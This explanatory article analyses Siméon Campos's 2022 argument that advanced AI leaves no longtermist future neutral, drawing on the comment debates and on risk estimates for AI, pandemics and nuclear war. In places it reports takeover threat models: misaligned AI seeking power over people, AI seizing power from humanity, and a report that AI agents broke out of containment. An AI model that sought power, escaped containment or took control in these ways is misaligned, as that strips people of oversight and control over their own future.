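# Siméon Campos's 2022 claim that no longtermist scenario is "AI neutral"

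## What Campos argued

The claim that no future is "AI neutral" comes from an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. In *Longtermists Should Work on AI: There is No "AI Neutral" Scenario*, simeon_c and Amber Dawn (2022) argued that advanced AI will probably make the far future either extremely good or extremely bad. They concluded that people who care most about the far future, and who want their careers to do as much for it as possible, should in most cases work on AI.

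The essay appeared on 7 August 2022 and drew about sixty comments. The ideas are Siméon Campos's (username simeon_c). He explained them to Amber Dawn Ace, a freelance writer and editor, who wrote them up as part of an experimental internship programme run by the EA organisation Nonlinear.

Campos had by then spent at least a year thinking about advanced AI and had turned his career towards it. According to Foresight Institute's short biography, *Simeon Campos*, he worked for a year on a language-model startup in 2021 and co-founded EffiSciences. *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, describes EffiSciences as a French non-profit that began in January 2022 and worked on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Campos later founded SaferAI, which studies how AI companies manage risk and grades them on it. Semafor called him SaferAI's chief executive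 in July 2025, and the OECD's biography, *Siméon Campos*, lists him as its founder and a board member. In a talk that August, *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) said that SaferAI also advises governments and companies.

### The ideas behind the argument

Longtermism, as Campos uses the word, is the view that most of what matters morally lies in the far future. The usual reason is that, if humanity lasts, far more people will live later than are alive now. Alexander (2022), a psychiatrist and blogger, gives an example of a choice this view would change in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. A donor can either lift one billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death and only people now alive count, the two options have the same expected value (the average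 of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability), each equivalent to preventing 100 million deaths. A longtermist also counts everyone who would never be born after the war, and so prefers to remove the risk of war. Alexander doubts that such neat choices often come up in practice.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Extinction risk covers only the death of every human being. An unrecovered collapse, in which civilisation breaks down and never regains its potential, is an existential catastrophe even though people survive.

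Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Campos's only reply to readers who think AGI is impossible is that the existence of human beings proves general intelligence is possible. An AI is aligned if its goals fit those of the people it is meant to serve, and misaligned otherwise.

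In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, the AI safety researcher Nanda (2022) briefly explains why a misaligned AI might be dangerous. AI systems mostly work by optimising for some objective, they can find unexpected ways of reaching it, and people are bad at specifying the right one. Power is useful for almost any objective. If a system is better than people at some important tasks, can make and carry out plans, and understands what it would gain from having power over people, it may therefore have a reason to seek power and compete with humanity for it. Nanda compares the position of people in that case to that of gorillas, which survive essentially because humans want them to. He is not certain of the argument, and puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

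### The argument, step by step

Campos does not number his premises, but they fall into this order:

1. Longtermists want humanity to survive, and they want whatever they value, such as happiness, knowledge or wealth, to grow faster.
2. Superintelligence would affect both survival and growth.
3. Its effect will probably be extremely good or extremely bad.
4. No other risk of the next few decades is nearly as serious.
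5. Extra work on AI does so much good that it beats work on any other cause, even if each new worker adds less than the last.
6. So most longtermists who put impact above everything else should do work that influences how AI turns out.

Campos supports the growth half of the opening premise with a comparison to COVID-19, where small differences in the rate of spread made huge differences to how many people caught the disease. Compound growth does have this effect. Something that grows by 2 per cent a year is about 7 times as large after a century, and at 3 per cent it is about 19 times as large. But an epidemic stops growing when it runs out of people to infect. If wealth or the number of happy lives also has a ceiling, faster growth mainly means that humanity reaches it sooner. That may still be worth a good deal, but it is worth much less than surviving to reach the ceiling at all, so the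 argument probably depends more on survival than Campos's equal treatment of growth and survival suggests.

To argue that superintelligence leads to extreme outcomes, Campos lists three possibilities: it is misaligned and kills everyone, it is misaligned but benign, or it is aligned and speeds up the growth of whatever people value. The benign case looks the least extreme, and he does not elaborate on it. Commenters disputed both that case and the completeness of the list.

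The fourth premise is the one Campos expects readers to dispute. He calls the size of biological risk, mainly from pandemics and engineered diseases, the biggest crux of the essay. If a pandemic could end humanity's future about as easily as AI could, his conclusion would not follow. He thinks extinction by disease in the next few decades is very unlikely, and he expects transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution) in that period.

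The fifth premise rests on a disagreement with some effective altruists who favour a portfolio approach, in which the movement divides its people and money among several causes because nobody knows which matters most. Campos accepts this reasoning for causes of similar importance, or where returns fall quickly as more people join, but he denies that AI is such a case. He says that no other cause has upsides and downsides as large, and that the returns to AI work would stay well above those of other causes even after falling. The essay contains no estimate of what one more worker on AI achieves, or of how fast that figure drops, so a reader who doubts this premise has little to check.

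Campos argues that even readers who disagree with him about alignment should work on AI. He says someone who thinks AGI is impossible to align should try to stop its development or make an unaligned AGI that is still beneficial. Someone who expects AGI to be aligned without special effort should, in his view, work on how society governs it, and then on getting it built as soon as possible. The conclusion that they should work on AI holds under both views, but it leaves open whether to halt AGI or speed it up, so two people who follow his advice could spend their careers undoing each other's work.

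Campos counts more than research as "working on AI". He includes building up the EA community, coaching or assisting researchers, gaining political influence, earning a lot of money for the cause, designing websites for EA organisations, and writing plausible fiction about AGI. Because the list is so broad, he can say that few people lack suitable skills, and that even most longtermists trained in biology should move to AI work.

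### How strong the claim is

Campos makes stronger claims in the title than in the rest of the essay. In the title, he rules out any AI-neutral scenario and says longtermists "should work on AI". In the body, he says that AI will "likely" be extremely good or extremely bad and that "it's difficult to be AI-neutral", which leaves room for a future whose long-term value is about the same whatever happens with advanced AI. In the summary, he asks longtermists to "strongly consider" working on AI, or to consider other work that would influence it for the better.

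Campos also accepts that a longtermist may reasonably stay out of AI for personal reasons. He writes that most people care about things besides impact and that changing careers can require great sacrifices. He objects to the motivated reasoning of people who stay out for those reasons and then conclude that their present job is the most useful one.

Campos says he is more than 75 per cent confident in the claim, which is high for an argument with this many steps. If the conclusion needs three doubtful premises (extreme outcomes, no comparable risk, high returns to extra work) and these are independent, he would have to be about 91 per cent sure of each to be 75 per cent sure of all three. The premises are not really independent, and the conclusion might be true for some other reason, so this calculation is only a rough guide to how much certainty the argument requires.

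### Three claims in one

The essay does not distinguish between three claims that could be true or false separately. The non-neutrality claim is that advanced AI will change the long-term future. The comparison claim is that no other risk is nearly as important as AI. The career claim is that nearly all longtermists who want the greatest impact should work on AI; in the comments, Campos put the proportion at 95 per cent or more.

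Even if no longtermist scenario is AI neutral, it doesn't follow that everyone should work on AI. An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose that humanity has a 98 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence without a pandemic that kills everyone, and that superintelligence is then as likely to bring about a superb future as to end the human race. AI is clearly not neutral here, and it is about 25 times as dangerous as disease. The chance of the superb future is 0.98 × 0.5, or 49 per cent.

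Suppose a virologist could raise the 98 per cent by three in a million by working on vaccines, or raise the 50 per cent by one in a million by moving to AI. Her effect in AI would be smaller because she would be new to the field. The vaccine work adds 3 × 0.5, or 1.5 in a million, to the chance of the superb future, while the AI work adds 1 × 0.98, or 0.98 in a million. She does more good by staying where she is, even though the non-neutrality claim and the comparison claim are both true.

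The difference is in tractability, meaning how much of a problem a given amount of extra work would solve. One virologist does not refute a claim about nearly everyone, but if a tenth of longtermists were in her position, the career claim would be too strong as Campos states it. His premise about returns to extra work is meant to rule this out, and it must do so without relying on the size of the stakes.

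One commenter, jooke, noticed a similar jump near the end of the essay, where Campos suggests that people who care about poverty, health or animals should work on AI as well. The claim that AI could transform a cause, jooke wrote, is far weaker than the claim that working on AI is the best way to help it. Campos answered that people could roughly calculate their effect on such a cause by measuring their effect on AGI. Even if he is right, the virologist can continue her research, because keeping people alive until AGI arrives is one way of affecting what it does for them.

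### The debate of 2022

Campos wrote while effective altruists were debating how to make the case for work on reducing AI and biological risks. In February 2022, Nanda had proposed making that case without first asking newcomers to accept controversial ideas about future generations. Nanda argued that if AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within one's lifetime, and biological risk at least a 0.1 per cent chance, almost any moral view gives enough reason to act. Nanda did not really identify as a longtermist but worked full-time on AI safety.

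Alexander made a similar case in April. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. If unaligned AI arrived that soon, it might kill his readers and not just their distant descendants, and he thought saying so was a better way to get people's attention.

The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* was about to introduce longtermism to a wide public, disagreed in a reply to Alexander. He wanted people to promote their actual goals rather than one means of achieving them. If progress in AI slowed, he wrote, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might move on to other things. Others might decide that the danger was small compared with how much aligned AI could benefit them personally, and try to speed AI up. MacAskill also distinguished longtermism,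 the view that people should do much more to protect future generations, from strong longtermism, the view that protecting them is the key moral priority of the present. Campos's definition, which places most moral value in the future, is closer to the strong version.

Campos was addressing people who were already longtermists, so he didn't need to settle which pitch worked better on strangers. But his longtermism affects the comparison claim. A longtermist considers a plague that kills 99 per cent of humanity far less bad than one that kills everybody, provided the survivors eventually rebuild, and Campos relies on this difference when he sets pandemics and nuclear war aside. Nanda granted that the distinction matters a lot to longtermists but cared less about it himself, because the collapse of civilisation seemed bad enough to him. Readers who share that attitude have to take pandemics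 and nuclear war more seriously than Campos does, even if they agree with him about how likely each is to kill everyone.

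## Could advanced AI leave the long-term future much as it was?

Campos's claim that no scenario is AI neutral is about the value of the whole future, which may last millions of years. AI could put everyone out of work and bring down governments and still be neutral in this sense if the effects eventually faded. So evidence that AI is changing the world quickly supports the claim less than it seems to, because the claim depends on whether any of the changes are permanent.

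### Outcomes missing from the list

Campos and Amber Dawn list three possibilities for a superintelligence, which could be lethal, benign or aligned. A commenter, MathiasKB, thought there were many more. When Campos asked for one that would change the conclusion, MathiasKB suggested three. Intelligence might peak near the human level, so that superintelligence added little to growth. An AI might be superhuman in one domain but unremarkable in others, and bring only limited growth, as most technologies do. Or people might first build emulations, working copies of human brains run on computers, which might transform the world before superintelligence arrived.

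Campos replied that even a human-level AI would handle data far faster than people do, and that its owners could double the number of AIs by doubling the number of chips. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), physical limits alone would allow computers on Earth to perform about 10^40 operations a year, and running a human brain for a year takes about 10^23. That is enough for 10^17 virtual workers, or more than ten million for each person now alive. Nobody expects to reach that limit soon, but even if AI peaked near the human level, its effects would clearly not stay small.

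Campos thought it very unlikely that superintelligence would stay confined to one domain, because researchers could adapt a model trained on text to images with little extra training. He gave brain emulations a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance of coming first, since nobody knew how to build them. That estimate has held up well, as four years later the systems that prove theorems and write software are trained models rather than brain emulations. MathiasKB soon granted that it was hard to imagine a compelling scenario in which AI doesn't radically alter the world, and questioned instead how far anyone should trust their own models of the future.

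Karl von Wendt, another commenter, doubted that a misaligned AI could be benign. He compared it to a rocket aimed at Jupiter's moon Europa that couldn't be steered. A tiny error at launch grows until the rocket misses by a huge distance, and he expected a small difference between an AI's goals and humanity's to grow in the same way. Campos answered that an AI might work out for itself what is good and pursue that. He thought this made most sense to people who give some credence to moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them.

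Whether AI is neutral doesn't depend on whether von Wendt or Campos is right. If von Wendt is right, the benign outcome becomes the lethal one, and if Campos is right, the future goes extremely well by a standard that humans did not choose. A benign AI would be neutral only if it let people run their own affairs and took little for itself, and neither of them described such an AI.

A more serious gap in the list is that it doesn't specify whom an aligned AI serves, which could be a dictator or the head of a company. Campos acknowledged this problem in another reply, where he said that alignment researchers had a blind spot about politics, including the question of what would stop people whose aligned AI made them a thousand times as powerful as everyone else from ruling the world. A permanent dictatorship of this kind would count as "aligned" on his list, though it could be one of the worst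 futures on it.

### AI abilities in late 2026

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, sceptics in his field said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment or solved Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He writes that these things had happened by September 2026. The best human mathematicians had failed for decades to solve such problems, so AI did not peak near the human level, at least in mathematics.

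Superintelligence confined to some domains is harder to dismiss. A computer can check a proof, so developers can let a model make enormous numbers of attempts and reward the ones that work. Much other work has no such test. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced when they tried to do open-ended AI research. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Campos's evidence about text and images showed that skills carry over from one kind of data to another. It is still an open question whether they carry over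 from problems with checkable answers to problems without them.

The best-developed view on which such uneven AI might leave the long-term future alone comes from Narayanan and Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. With Bommasani, they now argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. This limit alone does not make AI neutral, because a change that takes a century to arrive can last as long as one that takes a year.

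The comparison with electricity is a bigger problem for Campos. If people were bound to discover electricity eventually, its discoverers mainly affected when that happened, and AI's developers might likewise mainly affect when its benefits arrive. But an AI that was superhuman only at designing viruses or breaking into computers could still help somebody do damage that no later generation could repair.

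### What faster growth is worth

Campos describes the good outcome almost entirely in terms of faster growth, and how much that is worth depends on whether growth ever stops.

Suppose humanity lasts a billion years, and the value of each year rises to a ceiling and stays there. Reaching the ceiling 100 years sooner replaces up to 100 poorer years with years at the ceiling, which adds about one part in ten million to the value of the future. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds one part in a hundred, which is 100,000 times as much.

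The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) made this comparison in *Astronomical Waste*, nearly two decades before Campos. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years, even though he thought delay would waste an enormous number of potential lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still gave priority to reducing risk because galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can change the date of settlement only by years or decades.

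A more general version comes from the philosopher Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws the value of each year as a curve over time, so that the total value of the future is the area under the curve. If all progress happens *d* years earlier and the date of humanity's end stays fixed, the total rises by about

(value of a year at the end − value of a year now) × *d*.

The length of the future does not appear in this formula. If the chance of surviving the present dangers rises by a factor *g* (from 80 to 81 per cent, say, which makes *g* 1.0125), the gain is

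(*g* − 1) × average value of a year × length of the future.

This gain grows with the length of the future. Ord estimates that, for a species that lasts a million years, bringing progress forward by one year is worth about as much as improving the odds of survival by one part in a million. He thinks improving the odds by that much is far easier.

Campos might reply that he wants a permanently higher rate of progress, not a one-off head start. Ord considers this too. If civilisation always achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, the gain increases with the length of the future. But it also depends on how much more valuable the final years are than the average year, and that difference almost disappears if humanity spends nearly all its time with value at its ceiling.

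Faster progress can make things worse. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the effect depends on what ends humanity. If the cause is external, such as the death of the Sun, faster progress means humanity spends more years at its highest level. If the cause is a technology that humanity will invent, faster progress also brings the end sooner. Forethought compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song. Since AI may be a technology of this kind, speeding it up is a doubtful way to help the far future.

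The growth premise would hold under several assumptions. One is that value grows exponentially until the end. At 2 per cent a year, a one-year head start would make every later year 2 per cent better, which is as useful as raising the chance of survival from 50 to 51 per cent. But after ten thousand years, each year would be worth about 10^86 times as much as a year now, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

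The speed of light also limits growth. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) shows that a civilisation whose energy use grows exponentially must expand its borders ever faster, until they would have to move faster than light. If resources are proportional to the volume of space it occupies, growth of 2 per cent a year hits this limit at a radius of about 150 light years. After that, resources can grow at most with the cube of time. If value grew that way for a billion years, arriving 100 years early would add about four parts in ten million to the total, still 25,000 times less than a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival.

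The premise is also stronger if the future is short. Over 10,000 years, reaching the ceiling a century sooner is worth about as much as the percentage point. The premise is stronger too on a person-affecting view, which gives weight to people who exist or will exist anyway but none to creating more people. Bostrom notes that someone with this view has a strong reason to want the benefits sooner, because people alive today will miss them if they die of old age first. Few of Campos's longtermist readers would make either assumption. They might more easily accept that aligned AI would get humanity through a dangerous period sooner, but that is an argument about survival.

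By these calculations, Campos's aligned outcome looks surprisingly neutral. If civilisation would have reached the same level without AI, an AI that only speeds up its progress changes the value of the future very little. To be extremely good, AI has to prevent a catastrophe or make the future permanently better.

### When AGI might arrive

An AGI built in 2300 could change the future as much as one built in 2030. The date mattered to Campos because he was comparing AI with other dangers of the next few decades. He relied on Cotra's forecast for transformative AI and called it arguably an upper bound. In the comments, he said he leaned towards a date before 2030.

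David Mears pointed out that a reader could rank another risk above AI without thinking AGI impossible. In his example, biological risk has a 10 per cent chance of ending everything each century, while AI has a 5 per cent chance this century and a 10 per cent chance in each later one. Humanity would then have an 85.5 per cent chance of surviving this century. Removing the biological risk would raise that to 95 per cent, while removing the AI risk would raise it only to 90 per cent, so Mears would work on biological risk, other things being equal.

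The reasoning is sound, but the world in Mears's example has little long-term future to protect. If both risks stay at 10 per cent a century, humanity lasts about five more centuries on average. Preventing extinction has enormous long-term value only if the danger later falls very low and stays there. Campos thought AGI could bring this about, because humanity would most likely escape the other risks too if AGI went well. On that view, the later centuries in Mears's example would be much safer than he supposes.

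Mears's 5 per cent could mean that AGI will come late or that it will not be very dangerous when it comes. By November 2026 few forecasts supported a late arrival:

- Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away.
- Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year on the current course, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports.
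- In a debate summarised by Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI surpassing every human expert, above 50 per cent. Ege Erdil put it at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

The faster forecasts mostly assume that AI will soon automate AI research, and the rejected papers that Kapoor and colleagues describe are evidence against that assumption. But even Erdil's median falls well within this century. Anyone who still accepts Mears's figure has to argue that AGI will probably be safe.

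The date may also affect how good the future is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045, assuming in each case that humans avoid an AI takeover. It estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more with automation by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because a rushed transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2035 future is also worth 55 to 90 per cent more than the 2045 one, mainly because Forethought expects authoritarian governments to have gained influence by 2045. These are rough guesses, and the second depends on contestable views about China. But if they are roughly right, the date matters far more through politics than through growth, since the eight years between 2027 and 2035 are less than one part in a hundred million of a billion-year future.

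### Who guides the future

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, asked why many longtermists had turned from extinction to dangers such as extreme concentration of power. She suggested that aligning AI looked easier than people had feared, because current models understand vague human requests quite well. She also suggested that AI was advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to plan to control it, but too fast for governments to prepare. She was unsure how far to follow the trend, arguing that most attempts to shape the distant future lose their effect within years or centuries, whereas extinction is permanent.

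William MacAskill replied that AI safety is "about who we want to guide the future", not about whether there will be one. He thought that the human species would survive in most cases where AI takes power from humanity, and that AI would go on to settle the stars in nearly all such cases. If a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable. He therefore thought there was a less than 1 per cent chance that an event by 2100 would stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. He put the chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully changes the long-term value of the civilisation descended from Earth at above 50 per cent.

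He expected humans to survive because keeping them alive would take few resources. Present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so humans could survive if a few AIs cared very slightly about them, perhaps out of nostalgia, scientific curiosity or an old promise. He put the chance that humans would survive past 2100 after losing power at perhaps 80 per cent. Other commenters disagreed. Tristan Katz found the arguments for extinction compelling if humans lost power, and Linch expected a takeover to kill either under 5 per cent of people or over 95 per cent.

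MacAskill's position also implies that AI is not neutral, but for a different reason than Campos's. The survivors in MacAskill's scenario might live well on one planet while AI decided what happened to everything else. In Ord's framework this can matter as much as extinction, because improving every future year by 1 per cent has the same value as a 1 per cent increase in the chance of having those years at all. This holds only if the improvement would never have happened otherwise, a condition that is hard to meet and that Hutchinson hesitates over.

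The most plausible AI-neutral future is one in which humanity survives AI and later generations undo whatever it did. History offers some support for this, since dictators die and new technologies upset old powers. Hutchinson herself notes that AI might remove the first safeguard by making rulers immortal. Ben Millwood replied that people who expect humanity to become safe from extinction usually expect it to do so by spreading through space, where no single disaster can reach everyone. If distance protects people, it may also protect their institutions and values, including bad ones.

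## Could pandemics, nuclear war or climate change end humanity's future?

The commenter Tom Shlomi objected that Campos was too dismissive of other existential risks (X-risks). Campos replied that there was "no other literal X-risk". He agreed that pandemics and nuclear war could be terrible catastrophes, but doubted that either would kill everyone. His comparison claim depends on some people surviving and being able to rebuild.

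### Ord's estimates

The best-known estimates come from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. According to simeon_c and Amber Dawn, Ord thinks people are three times more likely to "go extinct" because of AI than biological risks. They add that many people, including Campos, think he vastly overestimates the biological risks.

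But Ord's figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe, including collapse without recovery and permanent dystopia as well as extinction, as MichaelA points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. In *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) quotes Ord as writing that most of the existential risk from natural pandemics comes from permanent collapse. If the same is true of engineered pandemics, Ord's 1 in 30 estimate could be right even if no disease could kill everyone. His figure for AI may likewise include futures in which people survive but lose control.

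The ranking is also uncertain. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the true figures were 1 in 30 for AI and 1 in 10 for pandemics, the order would reverse.

Thorstad thinks the pandemic estimate is too high. He reviews the book's evidence on laboratory accidents, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of biotechnology, and finds mostly facts that sceptical experts already accept, with little argument that they imply a risk of 1 in 30. A commenter replied that the estimate also has to cover the biotechnology of the 2080s, which nobody has evidence about yet. Thorstad also thinks leading estimates of AI risk are exaggerated, so his criticism helps Campos less than it otherwise would.

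In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of the four estimates had moved far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen because emissions were no longer on the worst path scientists had considered, and the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the loss of a donor that had provided about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction.

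### Killing the last 1 per cent

If a disease infected everyone and killed 99 per cent of them, 80 million of the world's eight billion people would survive. Campos assumed that the minimum viable population, the smallest group that could repopulate the Earth, is about 1,000. For the population to fall from 80 million to 1,000, more than 99.99 per cent of the survivors would also have to be killed. Campos argued that only a deliberate killer could do this, and that no one has ever killed 70 million people.

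Survivors might also starve without anyone hunting them down. On this question Campos relied on a study of civilisational collapse by Luisa Rodriguez, and he said that he deferred to her almost completely on the minimum viable population. She put it at 100 to 1,000 people. She then asked how likely extinction would be, within about a generation, after three catastrophes:

- Half of humanity dies, but buildings, roads and the climate are unharmed. She calls extinction exceedingly unlikely.
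- A nuclear war and the cold that follows it kill 90 per cent of people. She calls extinction very unlikely.
- A war with nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99 per cent, leaving 800,000 people. She calls extinction fairly unlikely.

Food already in shops and warehouses would give survivors time to learn to farm and fish, and between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. In models of a nuclear winter after a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10°C in the Southern, so farming might continue in Australia and New Zealand. Ord likewise knew of no scientific account of how a war fought with present arsenals could cause extinction, though he expected the arsenals to grow.

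Rodriguez's arithmetic depends on survivors being scattered. If eight million people survived in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that every group died out would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. But this assumes the groups' fates are independent. If there were even a 1 per cent chance of a single danger that would kill them all, the chance of extinction would be at least 1 per cent, however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that links between the groups would make extinction more likely, and she worries about survivors all ending up in one region.

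She also thinks that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, because failed harvests and natural disasters could wipe out a population that small. By her estimate, Campos's threshold of 1,000 is therefore too low. Even her higher threshold doesn't support his critics, though, since a catastrophe would still have to kill at least 99.9 per cent of the 80 million.

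A bigger problem is that he relies too heavily on the study, which Rodriguez called a first step. She spent only about an hour each on whether small groups would find each other and on natural disasters. She also left out the chance that people would survive but never rebuild civilisation.

### Undetected spread

Campos had written about extinction by disease before, in a post based on three weeks of reading and two months of conversations. He thought a disease was very unlikely to kill nearly everyone if people knew about it in time to isolate themselves, so he saw the main danger as a disease that spread around the world before anyone noticed it.

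Campos proposed metagenomic sequencing as a defence. It reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal an unfamiliar organism without anyone knowing what to look for. Humanity survives if one country does, so he suggested that screening most people who enter the United States, at a cost of about $1 billion a year, might remove much of the risk. One commenter pointed out that during COVID-19 the countries best at detecting the disease were not the best at controlling it. Campos answered that preventing extinction is easier than controlling a pandemic, because it would be enough for some people to hear the warning and take shelter.

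In the 2022 essay he expected this technology to prevent undetected pandemics "in the next few years". Four years later, there is little sign of a system on that scale. In 2024 Ord still described sequencing waste water and airport air as something that could be done. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends that the United States fund nationwide upgrades to its monitoring of waste water and air. So some monitoring exists, but governments have built less of it than Campos expected. He had other reasons to think extinction by disease unlikely before 2050, such as the difficulty of engineering a sufficiently dangerous pathogen.

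### Collapse without recovery

Gideon Futerman, another commenter, made the strongest objection to the comparison claim. He argued that survivors who could rebuild civilisation might still fail to, because progress may have depended partly on luck and a second disaster could strike while people were weak. He thought Campos looked for a single event that would kill everybody and overlooked hazards that make one another worse. This applies especially to climate change, which the essay dismisses in one sentence, with a link. A hotter climate is very unlikely to kill everyone by itself, but it could make a war more likely or the recovery from one harder.

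Arepo quantified the objection by supposing that civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of recovering fully from a collapse, which would make a collapse on average a tenth as bad for the long-term future as extinction. Campos thought the chance of failing to recover was much lower than 10 per cent, but he worked out what would follow from Arepo's figure. Using Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent risk from AI, he calculated that a collapse caused by disease would need a 5 per cent chance of happening this century to be even a twentieth as serious as AI (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005). The calculation is correct, but the 5 per cent threshold falls if AI is less dangerous than Ord believes. If the risk from AI is 0.4 per cent, the threshold is 0.2 per cent.

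Campos gave Futerman three reasons to expect recovery: it would be surprising if humanity had found the only possible route to progress, large stocks of materials would remain, and people are very adaptable. These reasons are sensible, but they don't show whether the chance of failing to recover is one in ten or one in a thousand. History doesn't show this either, because there has never been a worldwide collapse. Campos admitted that he had not thought about the question in depth and could change his mind quickly. His essay had named a collapse without recovery as one of the most likely ways for him to be wrong.

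Shlomi made the related point that a catastrophe with many survivors would still affect whether, when and how people build AGI. Campos replied that avoiding death from AGI is more important than avoiding a delay of a hundred years. He is right that a delay matters little by comparison, but this doesn't address how people build AGI. After a nuclear war, hostile governments might rush to build AGI for use against each other and take less care to align it.

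### Scenarios too dangerous to describe

Campos challenged Shlomi to tell a story in which nuclear war or a biological weapon kills everyone, with a probability for each step. He said that multiplying these probabilities would give a very low number. He could think of many AI scenarios with a 1 to 10 per cent chance of killing people, but none for disease. Futerman objected that this test favours simple dangers over complex ones. Campos agreed that it also gives only a lower bound, because the total risk includes scenarios nobody has thought of.

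Ben Stewart raised a different problem, that a detailed account of how a disease could kill everyone might help someone cause such a pandemic. Evan R. Murphy suggested sharing such accounts privately. Campos argued against this because, if each of ten people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all ten keep it is only about 60 per cent. He preferred to discuss overall probabilities.

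That rule is sensible, but it defeats his challenge. If people who know of a convincing scenario shouldn't describe it even in private, their silence isn't evidence that no such scenario exists.

Campos then asked Stewart for the probability of extinction from biological causes by 2045. Stewart was taking part in a forecasting tournament and could not give a figure, but said the probability was "at least substantially higher than 1/10,000". Campos suggested that a danger that depends on secret knowledge would stay unlikely while the secret was kept. Another commenter answered that the knowledge might leak, or become obvious to everyone by 2035, and Campos conceded the point.

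Scientists have since warned about mirror bacteria, a danger that nobody in the thread mentioned. These hypothetical microbes would be built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through the environment and cause deadly infections in many species. The scientists thought making one would take at least ten years, and urged researchers not to try.

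The warning about mirror bacteria weakens the argument from scattered survivors, since groups on different continents would not have independent chances of survival if the same organism lived in the soil around all of them. Early detection would also help less, because people would have to hide from the organism indefinitely. But the warning doesn't show that mirror bacteria are as dangerous as AI.

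### The forecasting tournament

Stewart was referring to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say and for giving persuasive reasons.

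The table compares Ord's estimates with the tournament's median forecasts. Hadshar reports the results for AI and the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war, and Williams reports the results for disease. The nuclear experts' figure comes from the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts on that cause: extinction by 2100 |
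|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Disease | 3.3% (engineered only) | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

AI is the largest risk in every column, as Campos would expect. Superforecasters rate it about thirty times as likely as disease to cause extinction, while experts rate it only three times as likely, the same ratio as in Ord's estimates. In these forecasts, "extinction" means a human population below 5,000, so they leave out most collapses from which humanity never recovers.

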